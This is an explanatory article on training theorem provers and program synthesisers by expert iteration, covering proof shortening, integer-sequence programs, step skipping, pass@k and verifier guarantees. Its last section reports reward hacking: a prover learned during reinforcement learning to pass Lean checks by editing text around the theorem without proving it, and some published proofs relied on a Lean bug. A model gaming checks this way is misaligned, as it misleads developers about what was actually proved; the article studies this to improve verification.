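Some of the shorter proofs are clear improvements on the teacher's. One theorem states that if $x$ is a negative integer and $24x$ leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 1,199, then $x$ is at most −449. Goedel-Prover's proof checks the values from −448 to −1 one by one. The smaller model replaced this with a single command, `omega`, which handles this kind of integer arithmetic automatically. Goedel-Prover did not find that proof in 64 attempts.

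The method also shortened Seed-Prover's four published Olympiad proofs by 44% to 54%. The researchers split each proof into its 14 to 88 separate theorems and shortened them individually. Each problem took about 3,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. A separate tool confirmed that each shortened proof still established the original statement.

Shorter proofs may also be better training material. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a base model, one on Goedel-Prover's proofs of a set of theorems (147 tokens on average) and the other on shortened proofs of the same theorems (85 tokens on average). The copy trained on the shortened proofs did about 2% better on miniF2F. The researchers call these experiments preliminary, and a difference this small could easily change with another training run.

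### How much does the training add?

Work from 2026 makes the contribution of training look smaller. In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose language model, Gemini 3 Flash, a searchable collection of 9,237 strategies for shortening proofs. They did not fine-tune the language model, but they did train the component that looks up the strategies. Their system shortened the same test proofs by 88.4% on miniF2F and 70.4% on PutnamBench, compared with 87.9% and 57.2% for repeated shortening with the specially trained model.

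One method made 30 calls to a large commercial model and the other made 2,432 attempts with a small one, so the comparison cannot show which is more efficient. Lu and colleagues also relied on learned examples. They extracted their strategies from more than 200,000 pairs of long and short proofs and stored them in a database, whereas expert iteration stores such knowledge in a model's weights.

*LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) tested the role of training more directly. It started with a conventional program that tries 15 standard proof commands in a fixed order to find a shorter way to finish each step. The program also deletes unused facts, and Lean checks every edit. One pass removed 19.7% of the tokens from a set of miniF2F proofs. Running the program on its own output until nothing changed raised this to 27.5%, more than any tested combination of the program and a neural network achieved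 on those proofs.

Neural networks did achieve further reductions on other sets of proofs, but models without extra training often did as well as trained ones. Training helped most clearly with rewriting whole proofs, where fine-tuning on the program's results raised the average reduction from 2.8% to 5.5%, though this was measured on only 19 PutnamBench proofs.

Bourigault also found that a model can learn a misleading pattern from valid edits. The program stopped at the first command that worked, so the successful command always came last in its records. A rule that picked the last command was therefore right every time, whatever the theorem was. When the program tried all 15 commands, this shortcut no longer worked. A trained model then chose the best command in 70.1% of the test cases, against 36.9% for the best model without such training, so it had also learned something useful.

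Lean can verify that each replacement proof is valid, but a model trained on those proofs may still learn patterns that come from the search used to find them. To show that training caused an improvement in any form of expert iteration, researchers need to compare the trained model with one that lacks that training but uses the same search and the same number of attempts.

### Shorter proofs that run slower

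Shortened proofs usually ran faster in Lean. After repeated shortening, 114 of the 194 miniF2F proofs ran more than 10% faster, and 56 of those ran more than 50% faster. A few became much slower, because a short command can start a long computation.

In one example from *ProofOptimizer*, shortening a proof increased its running time from 4.9 seconds to 74.6. The theorem states that two positive whole numbers with greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112 add up to at least 72. The original proof assumes a smaller sum and goes through the 71 possible values of the first number. A quick test eliminates 69 of them, and the proof tries values of the second number only for the other two. The shortened proof leaves out the test and tries all 71 values of the second number for each value of the first, so it checks about 5,000 combinations instead of about 140.

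The researchers then repeated the shortening with a different measure, heartbeats, which are Lean's count of the work it does. They kept a new proof only if it needed fewer heartbeats. None of the miniF2F proofs was now slower than the original, and 81 ran more than 50% faster. This is mostly because the rule prevents a proof's heartbeat count from rising, just as a proof's length could not rise in NeuRes.

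The faster proofs were only a little longer. The average miniF2F proof finished at 96 tokens instead of 75, while its heartbeats fell from about 36,300 to 10,400. The model had still trained only on shortening proofs, so the improvement came entirely from changing which proofs the search kept.

The link between length and speed is less clear. The researchers found that heartbeats and length generally rose together, while Lu and colleagues found only a weak relation between length and compilation time in their own data. Optimising both at once avoids relying on that link. Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026), in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, did this with a language model that proposed replacements for 60 existing proofs. Their program kept a replacement only if it improved a combined measure of length and checking cost and Lean accepted it in every required version. The finished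 proofs passed all 127 of these version checks. The system won the open-source section of a 2026 competition, which also suggests that the replacement rule can be useful in a search outside a training loop.

### Programs for integer sequences

Earlier work applied replacement to programs and needed no teacher. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists hundreds of thousands of sequences, such as the primes and the Fibonacci numbers. In *Alien Coding*, Gauthier, Olšák and Urban (2023) trained a neural network to read the listed terms of a sequence and write a program that produces them. The programs used a minimal language with 14 symbols, and the first ones were generated randomly.

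In each round, the network proposed up to 240 programs for each of 351,663 sequences. A checker ran the programs and compared their outputs with every sequence in the encyclopedia, so a program written for one sequence could solve another. For every solved sequence, the system kept the smallest program and the fastest one, and the next network trained on both. *Learning Program Synthesis for Integer Sequences from Scratch* (2022) describes an earlier version that kept only the smallest.

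The random start solved 3,771 sequences. After 190 rounds, which took three months on a server with four graphics processors, the longest run had solved 78,118, or 22% of the total. The 2022 experiments solved 27,987, but the newer system also had a different network and a wider search, so the increase cannot be attributed to keeping the fastest programs. In a shorter test with the older kind of network, keeping both the smallest and the fastest programs solved slightly fewer sequences after 20 rounds (30,344) than keeping only the smallest (31,520) or only the fastest (31,421).

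The programs for the prime numbers show the replacement at work. Size counts the symbols in a program, and time approximates the number of processor instructions it needs:

| Program | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier program | 25 | 515,990 |
| Faster replacement | 33 | 98,390 |
| Smaller replacement | 23 | 519,654 |

The original program tests a number against every possible divisor up to the number itself. The faster one stops at roughly a sixth of the number, which is safe because any number that isn't prime has a divisor no larger than its square root. It needs eight more symbols to stop earlier, but takes less than a fifth of the time. The smaller program is two symbols shorter than the original and very slightly slower. Each replacement was better on one measure, so both became training targets.

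The change then spread to programs for other sequences, many of which contain a program for primes. In round 37, 18 of the stored programs used the earlier version. By round 43, none did, because the network had learned to write the newer versions and had rediscovered the larger programs with these inside. A stored improvement to one program could therefore lead to improvements in others, which a fixed collection of programs would not have allowed.

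Speed also affected what the system could discover, because the checker stopped any program that took too long. When Gauthier and colleagues gave all programs more time in round 159, the number of newly solved sequences rose to 860, from 178 in the previous round. Faster components have a similar effect, since they let larger programs finish within the limit.

Unlike Lean, this checker sees only part of what a correct solution has to do. Most sequences are infinite, and the encyclopedia lists a limited number of terms. To find out whether the programs were right beyond the terms they had been checked on, Gauthier and colleagues tested those for 40,577 solved sequences on 100 additional terms:

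| Result on 100 further terms | Smallest programs | Fastest programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ran out of time | 14,701 | 11,056 |
| Finished | 25,876 | 29,521 |
| Correct, among those that finished | 90.57% | 77.51% |

Roughly 2,400 of the smallest programs and 6,600 of the fastest ones finished but gave wrong results. A common error was using an approximation of a number such as π that is accurate enough for the listed terms but fails later. The fastest programs did worse, perhaps because skipping a calculation that matters only for later terms saves time. A program that does this can replace a correct one and become a training target, a danger that does not arise when Lean checks a complete proof.

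### Reasoning in fewer steps

Length is less exactly defined for written reasoning than for proofs or programs, and written reasoning usually can't be checked mechanically from beginning to end. *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used simple tasks with countable steps: rearranging equations written in unfamiliar symbols, adding numbers digit by digit, and following a list of turns to find the final direction. A script or fixed procedure served as the teacher by supplying the full solutions.

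They first trained a model to solve a problem in a stated number of steps, then asked it to solve the training problems in one or two steps fewer than the full solution. If the shorter attempt had the requested length and ended in the correct answer, they added it to the training data for the next round. For example, a full solution to $A \cdot B \cdot x \cdot C = D/F$ divides by $C$, $A$ and $B$ in turn, while a shorter one divides by all three at once.

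Every round of this loop trains on the original full-step solutions together with the latest model's successful shorter ones. The loop has no rule for keeping the shortest solution found so far, so the training data won't necessarily get shorter from one round to the next.

In the equation task, the model at first gave the right answer in only 8.14% of cases when asked to leave out one step and in 2.77% when asked to leave out two. Those few successes were enough to start the loop, and eventually over 90% of its shortened answers were correct. In the other two tasks, a model that had seen only full solutions ignored requests for fewer steps, so Liu and colleagues first gave it some ready-made shortened examples.

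To see what the data had taught, they trained fresh models on it without stating a number of steps. The table compares Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, after training on full solutions alone and after five rounds:

| Task | Average steps on familiar problems | Accuracy on familiar problems | Accuracy on longer problems | Accuracy on the longest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
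| Equations | 3.19 → 2.43 | 99.87% → 99.80% | 85.91% → 90.67% | 7.94% → 8.10% |
| Addition | 2.86 → 1.46 | 100% → 99.17% | 0.06% → 13.97% | 0% → 4.75% |
| Directions | 7.01 → 6.45 | 100% → 100% | 90.00% → 89.33% | 42.00% → 51.80% |

The models used 8% to 49% fewer steps on familiar problems with almost no loss of accuracy. They also became more accurate on most of the longer problems, which had more variables, digits or turns than any in the training data. A model trained for a similar time on full solutions still scored 0% on the longer problems, so longer training alone does not explain the improvement.

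The improvement was uneven, and 14% is still a poor score for addition. In the direction task, the ready-made examples had already brought the average down to 6.28 steps, and the next five rounds raised it slightly to 6.45. A smaller model, phi-3-mini, gave stronger results in some cases. Its accuracy on the longer addition problems rose from 35.93% to 46.61%, and it used fewer than half as many steps.

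As in STaR, whether a solution entered the training data depended only on its final answer. A shorter solution could therefore contain a false step, or omit a necessary one, and still pass. Liu and colleagues examined individual steps in the addition task after training and found that calculations combining several digits at once had become more accurate. This is reassuring for addition, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer, but less so for tasks in which faulty reasoning can more easily lead to the right answer.

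## Why can the model exceed its teacher, and where does it stop?

A model can learn to produce better solutions than its teacher in four ways. It can write many solutions and train only on the best. It can average out mistakes the teacher makes inconsistently. It can apply a shortcut learned on one problem to others. And it can search for longer than the teacher did. Most systems combine several of these, so their headline results rarely show how much each contributes.

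### Keeping the better solution

Selection can produce better training targets before the model itself has improved at all. Suppose that 5% of a model's attempts at a proof are valid and shorter than the current target. If $q$ is this share and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of producing a better target, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts does so is $1-0.95^{32}$, or about 81%. The model finds a better target for roughly four problems in five, even though 95% of its attempts don't produce one.

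The calculation assumes that the 5% success rate applies to every problem. If the model succeeds in 10% of attempts on half the problems and never on the other half, the average is still 5%, but 32 attempts per problem improve only 48% of the targets. Real problems vary in difficulty, so using the average success rate overstates how much selection helps.

Each replacement also makes the next one harder, because a new proof has to beat a shorter target. If $q$ falls from 5% to 1%, the chance of at least one improvement in 32 attempts falls from 81% to 28%. Training counteracts this by making the model more likely to write proofs like its best ones. The targets keep improving steadily only while training raises $q$ about as fast as the replacements lower it.

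All of this requires that checking a solution be easier than finding one. Without a check, picking one of the 32 attempts at random gives a valid proof 5% of the time, the same as making a single attempt. Picking the shortest could be even worse, since a proof can be short because it leaves out necessary steps. Lean avoids this problem because it can check whether a proof is valid without being able to find one.

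"Easier" here means that checking takes less ingenuity, though it may still take a lot of computing. *Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of an earlier version of the prover whose proofs *ProofOptimizer* shortened. In one round, writing 16 proofs for each of 1.78 million statements took six hours on 64 GPUs, and checking them took ten hours on 8,000 CPUs.

### Averaging out inconsistent mistakes

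A model can beat its teachers even when nobody checks or selects their solutions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this can happen. Let $f_i(y\mid x)$ be the probability that expert $i$ chooses output $y$ in situation $x$. A model that perfectly imitates the pooled data of $k$ experts learns their average,

$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x).$$

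If the model samples its outputs from this average, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it cannot exceed the best expert's. It can exceed that score when it samples at a temperature near zero, which makes it almost always choose its most probable output. Zhang and colleagues proved that sampling at a low enough temperature beats every expert if and only if always choosing the most probable output would.

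Suppose a single expert faces ten possible moves, one of them correct. It plays the correct move 40% of the time and otherwise picks any of the ten at random. Overall, it plays the correct move 46% of the time and each wrong move 6% of the time. A copy that reproduces these frequencies is also right 46% of the time, but a copy that always plays the most probable move is right every time. This works because the expert's mistakes are spread over nine moves, so no wrong move is as frequent as the correct one. If the expert made the same mistake whenever this position came up, the copy would learn that mistake as the best move.

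The same effect can combine the strengths of several experts who are each reliable in a different kind of situation and guess at random elsewhere, as long as the test includes at least two of these kinds of situation. The proofs assume unlimited data and a model that can represent any set of probabilities. They also assume that every expert is equally likely to have labelled any given situation.

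Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess games from the website Lichess. They trained three models to predict the next move, each using only games by players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included moves and results but no ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data, but the 1500 model did not exceed 1500.

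Low temperature made a large difference in only a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, it raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different positions.

The third model's failure also fits the theory. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in this way. The stronger group's moves in common positions were also less varied, which leaves less for averaging to correct. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their models removed errors, not that they found ideas beyond human players.

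NeuRes always takes its highest-scoring step, so averaging may explain some of the shorter proofs its network produced after imitation alone. Averaging cannot explain how repeatedly replacing the target proofs then shortened nine in ten of them, because the targets kept changing during that process.

### Carrying a shortcut to other problems

Training on one solution changes how the model approaches other problems. Suppose a useful trick appears in 5% of the attempts at one problem and in 0.1% of the attempts at a harder, related one. With 32 attempts at each, the model has an 81% chance of finding the trick on the easier problem and a 3% chance on the harder one. If training on the first success raises the rate on the harder problem to 2%, the model has a 48% chance of solving it in the next round. Without this training, that chance would stay at 3% in every round.

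Polu and colleagues tested this in 2022, in the first application of expert iteration to theorem proving. They used their model to guide one proof search for each of about 25,000 theorems from Lean's mathematical library. They added the successful searches to the training data and fine-tuned the same starting model again on everything collected so far. The model also learned to estimate how long the rest of a proof would be, and the search prioritized goals that seemed to need short proofs.

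Over eight rounds, the share of new library theorems that the model could prove in one search rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. It proved 19,476 of the training theorems in the ninth round, up from 17,390 in the first, while their average proof length fell from 4.8 to 4.0. People had already written proofs of all these theorems, but by the ninth round the model had generated over 90% of the training data.

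Polu and colleagues tested whether the extra searching alone explained the gains by running a second loop that kept searching but never retrained the model. The loop with retraining improved considerably faster, even after they accounted for the computing time that retraining used, so the difference came from what the model had learned between rounds.

The clearest case involved 5,600 artificial inequalities, which a program built by combining standard theorems to a depth of up to six. The model received 100 sample proofs, all at depth one. The loop with retraining eventually proved only six of the 800 statements at depth six, but sampling alone proved none. The model had been given no proofs at that depth and reached it by first proving easier statements and retraining on those proofs.

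Later gains were sometimes smaller. In *Lean-STaR*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write an informal thought before each step of a Lean proof, then ran two rounds of expert iteration. With 32 attempts per problem, the share of miniF2F problems solved rose from 32.8% to 34.0% and then to 34.8%. The test has 244 problems, so the first round added about three solved problems and the second about two, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

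### Searching for longer than the teacher

A teacher often stops at the first solution it finds. A student that makes many attempts can therefore find a shorter one without being a better prover, as happened with NeuRes.

The theory of when search lets a learner pass a poor teacher goes back to Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*. Their algorithm, LOLS (locally optimal learning to search), builds a solution of $T$ decisions and trains on each decision as follows:

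1. The current model makes the earlier decisions.
2. The program tries every possible action at the next step.
3. For each action, either the teacher completes the solution, with probability $\beta$, or the current model does.
4. The program measures the loss of each completed solution, and the model trains to prefer actions that led to lower losses.

The mixture in step 3 is important because a poor teacher that completed every solution could make a promising action look bad by following it up poorly. If the model completed every solution instead, the algorithm would make no use of the teacher and would face a much harder learning problem.

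Chang and colleagues proved a bound on the result. Write $J(\bar\pi)$ for the expected loss of the learned policy, averaged over training, and $J(\pi^{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the teacher's. Let $D_t$ be the lowest expected loss that the learner could reach by changing only how it makes decision $t$. Then

$$\beta\left(J(\bar\pi)-J(\pi^{\mathrm{ref}})\right)+(1-\beta)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(J(\bar\pi)-D_t\right)\leq T\delta_N,$$

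where $\delta_N$ measures how far the learner's choices fall short of the best available ones during training.

The sum over $t$ is never negative, because leaving a decision unchanged is always an option. So when the right-hand side is small, either the learner is already far better than its teacher, which makes the first term strongly negative, or it is at least about as good as its teacher and could gain little by changing any single decision.

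This guarantee requires the program to try every alternative action and measure the loss each time. Even with unlimited data, the error term $\delta_N$ does not always shrink to zero. A policy that no single change can improve might still be poor if improvement requires two changes at once. Chang and colleagues also proved that, on some problems, an algorithm that changes one decision at a time needs on the order of $2^T$ updates, or about a trillion for $T = 40$ decisions, to reach even this limited kind of optimum.

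In practice, the algorithm did much better than this worst case. In one experiment, a program learned to work out the grammatical structure of sentences, using a teacher that chose arbitrary legal actions. When the teacher completed every solution, the trained program attached 75.8% of words correctly. With an equal mixture of teacher and model, it attached 89.4% correctly, close to the 90.5% it reached with an optimal teacher. These scores are for the trained program, but a teacher that acts arbitrarily could hardly score near 89% itself.

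*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapts the algorithm to language models. It points out a theoretical problem with mixing the two kinds of training signal directly, so it runs imitation-based training for a set number of rounds and then switches to reinforcement learning.

No comparable guarantee covers replacement loops, which sample whole solutions and don't try every alternative at every step.

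### Passing the first teacher with Goedel-Prover

Goedel-Prover shows several of these causes working together on a large scale. Its first teacher was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, then the strongest open model that wrote whole Lean proofs in one go. The teacher wrote 16 proofs for each statement, Lean checked them, and one randomly chosen valid proof per statement became training data. Lin, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a base model from the same DeepSeek family on this data. The resulting prover replaced the teacher as the source of new proofs, and in each round the researchers fine-tuned the base model again on the growing collection.

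This loop selects for validity but not for length. Its main aim was to prove more statements, so the researchers trained two language models to translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. The final pool held 1.64 million translated statements and 140,000 from an existing collection.

| Attempts per problem | First teacher | Goedel-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 50.0% | 57.6% |
| 3,200 | 54.9% | 62.7% |
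| 25,600 | 58.5% | 64.7% |

Goedel-Prover solved a larger share of miniF2F problems with 32 attempts per problem than its first teacher did with 3,200, so the improvement isn't just the result of a larger search at test time. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of expert iteration, because the two models trained on different statements. The researchers found that training on more statements made a better prover, even when the same model supplied all the proofs.

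### New solutions or likelier ones?

A trained model may solve more problems because it has gained new abilities or because it now more often produces solutions it previously found only occasionally. Researchers usually investigate which explanation holds with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, the expected pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$, the same formula as for selection.

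Two models can swap places as $k$ grows. Imagine a test with one easy and one hard problem:

| | Easy problem, per attempt | Hard problem, per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

After training, the model does almost three times as well with a single attempt but much worse with 256 attempts. It now solves the easy problem reliably but has nearly lost the ability to solve the hard one.

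Yue and colleagues (2025) reported a similar pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* According to *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025), Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a verifier improved results when the model had few attempts at a problem and worsened them when it had many. They concluded that such training mainly concentrates a model's outputs on correct answers the original model could already produce.

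He et al. found the same pattern in Lean. They trained a DeepSeek prover on 9,600 theorems with GRPO, a standard algorithm that favours attempts that score above the average for the same problem. On 200 new theorems, the trained model did much better than the original when each had up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse when each had several hundred.

They traced the problem to which proofs the training reinforced. For each of 800 problems, they ranked the correct proofs by how probable the original model had considered them. Training usually made the already probable proofs more probable, but almost never did so for the rarest. This matters for large $k$. If training multiplies the probability of a correct proof by 1.2, pass@512 rises from 63% to 70% on a problem the model used to solve once in 512 attempts, but stays at practically 100% on one it already solved half the time.

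He and colleagues did not conclude that reinforcement learning has to work this way. They reduced the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter when the model was already likely to write it. With this change and a second pass over each batch of attempts, a longer training run raised the share of new theorems proved from 78.3% to 84.3% with 32 attempts and from 83.1% to 88.8% with 128.

This counters the claim that training with a verifier must make a model worse at large $k$. It is weaker evidence that the model gained a new ability, because the method works by making rare solutions more common. In principle, a language model gives some probability to almost any text, so almost any proof is already possible before training. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the trained model finds proofs that the original would not find in a realistic number of attempts.

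Some evidence favours expert iteration by that standard. A loop that sampled without retraining did not solve the depth-six inequalities of Polu and colleagues, and *ProofOptimizer* found that expert iteration also shortened the best of 32 proofs. However, He and colleagues cite Dang and colleagues (2025), who found that expert iteration, too, can reduce success at large numbers of attempts.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed even within a single paper. *Compile to Compress* compares two ways of training Goedel-Prover-V2-32B on its own successes. One version trained only on proofs that the prover had written directly. The other trained on an equal mix of direct proofs and successful repairs of failed ones, and could use Lean's error messages to repair its attempts during the test. The table shows how many of 660 PutnamBench problems each version solved:

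| Version | 64 attempts | 128 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, direct proofs | 32 | 38 | 41 |
| Trained on its own direct proofs | 28 | 37 | 44 |
| Trained on repairs, random choice of what to repair | 63 | 80 | 104 |
| Trained on repairs, learned choice of what to repair | 63 | 82 | 110 |

Training on direct proofs barely helped, even though it used 43,000 examples and the repair version used only 22,400. This favours the view that a model gains little from studying what it can already do. The repair version's lead grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues reported. On the 38 miniF2F problems that the original model had failed to solve in 64 attempts, direct sampling solved 4 and repair with the learned choice solved 10.

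Not all of this gain came from expert iteration. Reading error messages helps on its own. With its built-in correction, the original prover had already solved 86 PutnamBench problems in 184 attempts, which is much closer to 110 than 41 is. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also wrote the explanations in the first set of repair examples. The safest reading is that repair reached proofs that direct sampling rarely finds, and that training contributed an unknown part of the improvement.

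### Solutions the model almost never writes

Expert iteration trains a model on its own successes, so it cannot start learning from a problem until the model has solved that problem once. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 32 attempts give an 81% chance of at least one success. At 0.1%, the model would need about 1,640 attempts for the same chance, and at 0.001% it would need about 164,000.

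Long solutions are especially likely to fall into this range. If a proof needs ten difficult steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Polu and colleagues reported that their model could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of mathematical reasoning, even though some individual steps impressed them.

Seeing an error often in training doesn't always teach the model to fix it. In *Compile to Compress*, about a quarter of the errors in the training data came from `linarith`, a Lean command for linear arithmetic, failing to find a contradiction. On hard problems, the trained model fixed only 0.07% of these errors. It fixed about 4% of the errors where Lean failed to synthesize something it needed, although these were much rarer in training. The paper suggests that the model learns to fix local mistakes more easily than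 errors caused by a flawed plan.

Even the wording of a problem can prevent the prover from solving it. Goedel-Prover's two translation models produced different Lean versions of a simple exercise about even functions. The prover solved one in 14 of 16 attempts and the other in none, apparently because the second defined "even function" separately before using it.

### Diversity loss

*ProofOptimizer* suggests that diversity loss may explain why reinforcement learning brought little benefit when the model had many attempts. Lin, Tang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they continued training Goedel-Prover with GRPO and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

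| Further training | Solved in 32 attempts | Solved in 3,200 attempts | Average proof length | Uses of `try` per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 62.7% | 298 | 1.50 |
| DPO | 60.3% | 64.6% | 486 | 10.89 |
| DPO preferring shorter proofs | 59.8% | 63.1% | 308 | 1.11 |
| GRPO | 60.5% | 63.1% | 355 | 5.16 |

GRPO's advantage over no further training fell from 3 percentage points at 32 attempts to 0.4 at 3,200. The proofs also became longer and more repetitive. Lean's `try` command attempts a step and continues if it fails, so adding more `try` commands rarely hurts a proof and occasionally helps. Preferring the shortest correct proof removed this pattern but did not restore the benefit of making many attempts.

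The average reward kept rising during GRPO training, while the share of problems solved in 16 attempts stopped improving after about 20 steps. The model was becoming more reliable on problems it could already solve, which increases the reward but not the number of problems solved.

In experiments by He and colleagues, reducing the reward for likely proofs preserved more variety but slightly worsened results with one or two attempts. The number of different proofs the model wrote fell at first and then recovered, whereas it kept falling under ordinary GRPO. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model prevented the decline at large $k$ but brought little improvement. In expert iteration, Dang and colleagues reduced the loss of variety by averaging the trained model's weights with those of an earlier version.

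The replacement rule could add to the problem, because it keeps only one solution per formula. Polu and colleagues instead kept every distinct step from successful proofs in all rounds, and found that removing duplicates was important for keeping the loop stable.

### Too few problems of the right difficulty

A problem helps the model learn only if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. In GRPO this follows directly from the training signal. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, the weight that the attempt receives is

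$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over all attempts at the same problem. When every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, no attempt differs from the average and the problem teaches the model nothing. With 16 attempts, a problem that the model solves half the time almost always gives a mixture. One that it solves 99% of the time does so in 15% of cases, and one that it solves 0.1% of the time in fewer than 2%.

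Lin, Tang and colleagues varied the difficulty of the training problems. The model scored 58.2% on miniF2F when trained only on problems that it solved in up to a quarter of its attempts, 60.4% when the limit was raised to a half, and 59.2% when problems that it always solved were included. The differences are small, but they suggest that training problems can be too hard as well as too easy.

Expert iteration has the same need for suitable problems. Goedel-Prover's later rounds show what happened when the supply of translated statements stayed fixed and when it grew:

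| Round | Statements available | Statements proved so far | Share proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 882,000 | 425,800 | 48.3% |
| 5 | 882,000 | 436,500 | 49.5% |
| 6 | 882,000 | 443,200 | 50.2% |
| 7 | 1,640,000 | 887,700 | 54.1% |
| 8 | 1,640,000 | 915,700 | 55.8% |
| 9 | 1,640,000 | 928,200 | 56.6% |

Two further rounds on the same 882,000 statements added 17,400 proved statements. One round on a larger pool then added 444,500. The totals count every success so far, so they would have risen a little even without training. Some of the remaining statements may also be false or badly translated, in which case no amount of training would help.

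A large pool of problems can still have gaps in difficulty. Polu and colleagues wrote 327 competition-style exercises in Lean by hand to prepare their model for miniF2F. The model solved only 100 of them, which they took as a sign that the exercises did not get harder gradually enough.

When the aim is shorter proofs, a solved problem also stops yielding better targets once the model has found its shortest proof. The three-step proof of the four-clause formula is already as short as possible, so further attempts at that formula can't improve on it.

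## What does an external verifier guarantee?

If a sound verifier checks every proof before it becomes a training target, the targets stay valid no matter how many rounds the loop runs or how the model changes. This guarantee covers only the stored proofs, with the formal statements taken as given. It also depends on the verifier being sound, and in July 2026 the developers of Lean had to fix faults in its kernel.

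### Why every later target is valid

Write $P_i^{(k)}$ for the target for problem $i$ after $k$ rounds, and $V(P)=1$ if the verifier accepts proof $P$. A sound verifier satisfies

$$V(P)=1 \;\Rightarrow\; P \text{ is valid}.$$

The rest follows by induction on the number of rounds:

1. The verifier checks the teacher's proofs before training begins, so every first target $P_i^{(0)}$ is valid.
2. Suppose that every target is valid after $k$ rounds. In the next round, each target either stays as it is or gives way to a proof that the verifier has accepted. Either way, $P_i^{(k+1)}$ is valid.
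3. Every target is therefore valid after any number of rounds.

This argument assumes nothing about the quality of the model. If 99 of every 100 attempts were nonsense, they would waste computing time but not reach the training data. If the verifier wrongly rejects some valid proofs, the loop misses improvements, but the training targets remain valid. Errors also cannot build up from round to round, whereas they do build up from step to step when a model only imitates a teacher.

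Proof assistants have relied on similar reasoning since the 1970s. *50 years of proof assistants* (Paulson, 2025) describes Edinburgh LCF, a system in which only a small kernel could create a theorem, and only by applying rules of inference to axioms or existing theorems. Users could write any procedure to search for proofs. A bad procedure might find nothing, but it could not produce a false theorem. In expert iteration, a neural network takes the place of the search procedure.

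Valid targets do not guarantee that the loop makes progress, because a problem on which every attempt fails keeps its old target, or has none if the teacher never solved it. A valid proof can also be hard to read. The model's new outputs carry no guarantee until someone checks them. *ProofOptimizer* trained its model only on proofs that Lean had accepted, yet Lean still rejected most of the trained model's attempts on PutnamBench. Lean also does not check any explanation of a proof that the model writes in ordinary language.

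Even for the stored proofs, three questions remain:

1. Does the checker accept only valid proofs?
2. Does the formal statement say what its author intended?
3. Does the selection criterion, such as length, measure the quality that the developers want?

The induction assumes that the answer to the first question is yes, and it has no bearing on the other two.

### Passing the check without proving the theorem

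A checker includes both its kernel and the programs that prepare a proof for the kernel, compare it with the original problem and report the result. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a gap in these programs while training a 560-billion-parameter prover at the Chinese company Meituan with a combination of expert iteration and reinforcement learning. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that passed the checks jumped.

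To pass, an attempt had to compile in Lean and keep the target theorem's original wording. However, the model could change the text around the theorem, which can affect how Lean interprets the theorem or what a proof may assume. The model had learned to pass by making such changes, without proving the original theorem.

The researchers wrote a stricter program that analyses the structure of the whole file and looks for illegitimate additions. They then returned to the 80th step and continued training with the new check. To compare the results, they had the affected model and the corrected one each write proofs for 1,024 training problems:

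| Checks applied | Affected model, step 100 | Corrected model, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean compiles the proof | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The whole file also passes the stricter check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

In a clear case of drift, the affected model ranked far ahead under the original checks, but the stricter check reversed the order. Of its 999 proofs that passed the original checks, 713 failed the stricter one.

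The corrected model still wrote 203 proofs that passed only the original checks. It may have kept some habits from before the 80th step, though the experiment does not establish this. The stricter program also checks for particular kinds of cheating, so it could miss a kind its developers had not thought of.

Other false proofs have reached published results. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug outside the kernel could make Lean report success for a theorem that had not passed the kernel's ordinary check. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

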